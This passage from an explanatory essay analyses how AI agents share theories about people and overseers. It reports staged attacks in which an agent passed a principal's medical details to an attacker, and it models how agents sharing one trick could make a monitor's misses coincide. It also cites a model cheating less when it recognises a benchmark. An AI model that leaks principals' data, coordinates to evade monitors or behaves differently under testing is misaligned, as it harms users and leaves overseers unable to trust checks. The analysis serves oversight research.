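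In another attack, three accounts run by one attacker separately contacted an agent about a fake audit, and each named the other two as people who could confirm it. Many agents complied. Others refused, including one that wrote that agreement among several accounts is not a credential.

These were staged attacks, and Microsoft Research describes individual cases rather than success rates. The false claim was also about an agent. The same process could plausibly spread a remark about a person, but agents may be more careful or less careful when the subject is somebody's principal.

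### From pooled observations to failed checks

The worry about shared theories is an argument with several steps, and the evidence for some of them is much better than for others.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Agents pool what they have observed about a person or overseer. | Observed for an automated scorer. For people, observed in staged attacks. |
| The pooled picture supports predictions that no single agent could make. | Correct as arithmetic under strong assumptions. Conjecture for real agents. |
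| Many agents act on the picture. | Observed |
| The overseer's checks then fail together. | Conjecture, with some support from tests of single models |

Without being asked, the agents on the Hugging Face board pooled what they had read and inferred about the scorer. Agents also share information about people. In one of Microsoft's attacks, an agent asked another about its principal and, within five messages, learned of a disability accommodation, a medical schedule, a preferred pharmacy and an emergency contact, which it passed on to the attacker. An attacker set this up, so it doesn't show that ordinary assistants compile profiles of their users. The workplace agents tested by YS and colleagues were poor at asking each other for missing facts, and tended to exchange most of what they knew within four rounds or not at all.

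Pooling can be powerful in principle. Suppose ten hotels' agents each know two yes-or-no facts about a guest. Each fact splits the population in half, and the facts are independent. In a city of a million people, one agent's two facts fit 250,000 of them. All twenty facts together fit about one person in

2²⁰ = 1,048,576,

so on average about one other person in the city would match them too. There is about a 39% chance that nobody else does, and if anybody does, it is usually only one or two people. Deleting the guest's name from the notes would therefore offer little protection.

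Real facts are less revealing. Knowing whether someone is retired makes it much easier to guess whether they are over 65, so the second fact adds little to the first. A rare condition helps identify the few people who have it, but learning that someone doesn't have it rules out almost no one. The agents would also have to know that their ten records describe the same guest. If they match the records by name, they already know who she is, and the profile only adds to what they know about her.

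Identifying Dana isn't the same as predicting what she will do. Suppose eleven hotels' agents have each dealt with her once, and each judges whether she gives in if a hotel waits. Each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least six of them are right is

Σ C(11, k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3¹¹⁻ᵏ, for k from 6 to 11, ≈ 92%.

This is an instance of Condorcet's jury theorem (1785). If ten of the agents are just repeating the eleventh, the majority is right only 70% of the time. A hotel that reads eleven matching notes can't tell from the notes alone whether the agents judged independently or repeated one another, so it may be far too confident about Dana.

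Agents can also make the same mistake without copying each other, particularly if they run on the same model. A standard formula says that when n judges' errors have correlation r, their average is worth that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, eleven judges are worth fewer than two. Pooling makes things worse if the judges are usually wrong. If each is right only 40% of the time, an independent majority of eleven is right about 25% of the time. The scorer theory shows that agreement among many agents is no guarantee of truth.

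Many agents can almost certainly act on a shared belief. Hundreds did so in the Hugging Face attack, and 42 commented on the false claim in Microsoft's test. Some agents refused to help in both cases.

It is harder to establish whether an overseer's checks would fail together. Suppose a monitor misses 30% of violations, and ten agents each commit one. If the misses are independent, the chance that it misses all ten is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. If all ten agents use the same trick because they share a theory of how the monitor works, the chance is 30%. The average miss rate is 30% in both cases, so a test that measures only the average wouldn't reveal the difference.

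Awareness of testing could cause a similar failure. If Fable 5.2 cheats 34% of the time in ordinary use but 7% of the time when it recognises a benchmark, an overseer who uses only recognisable benchmarks will conclude that the rate is about 7%. Running 10,000 tests instead of 100 wouldn't bring the estimate closer to 34%, because every copy reacts to the same cue. These percentages come from a single task designed to tempt models to cheat, so they illustrate the problem but don't measure its size in real use.

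There are also reasons to expect the checks to hold. A shared theory can be wrong, and an agent gains nothing by evading a check that doesn't exist. An overseer with several different monitors is harder to fool with one trick. Once an overseer catches one agent using a shared trick, they can search for others using it, which wouldn't be possible if each agent had found its own. None of these studies traced the whole process, from agents pooling observations of a human overseer to several checks failing at once.

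### What people gain from shared notes

Agents that share what they know about Dana can also serve her better. If a hotel chain's booking, reception and maintenance agents all read the note "needs step-free access", she won't have to explain her heart condition at every hotel, or find lift repairs scheduled for the morning she leaves. She might well prefer this to dealing with agents that each know nothing about her at first.

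Keeping track of what other agents know can improve both privacy and service. When YS and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to do this in tests, it leaked less information, and its overall score, which also counts useful sharing, rose from 15% to 40%.

Protective ideas can spread too. After the researchers' attacks started a discussion on Microsoft's platform, an agent wrote a manifesto about privacy that became one of the most popular posts. Other agents later echoed its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before. This shared theory about attackers made the agents' principals safer.

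A theory that agents have to write down to share is also easier to inspect than one each holds privately. Dana can ask to see the note "She gives in if you wait", dispute it and have it removed, though she would need to find every copy. She can't do any of this if twelve agents running on the same model each infer the same thing from the way she writes.

Companies have a reason not to run everything on one model, because models from different families agree less often without communicating. Agents in a mixed system are therefore more likely to need messages to arrive at the same theory, and an auditor can read those messages. The protection is only partial because different models still share some habits, and companies also have to test each model they add. Mixing models would help most with monitors, since a monitor that runs on the same model as the agents it checks may share their mistaken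 belief that a target is simulated and approve what they do.
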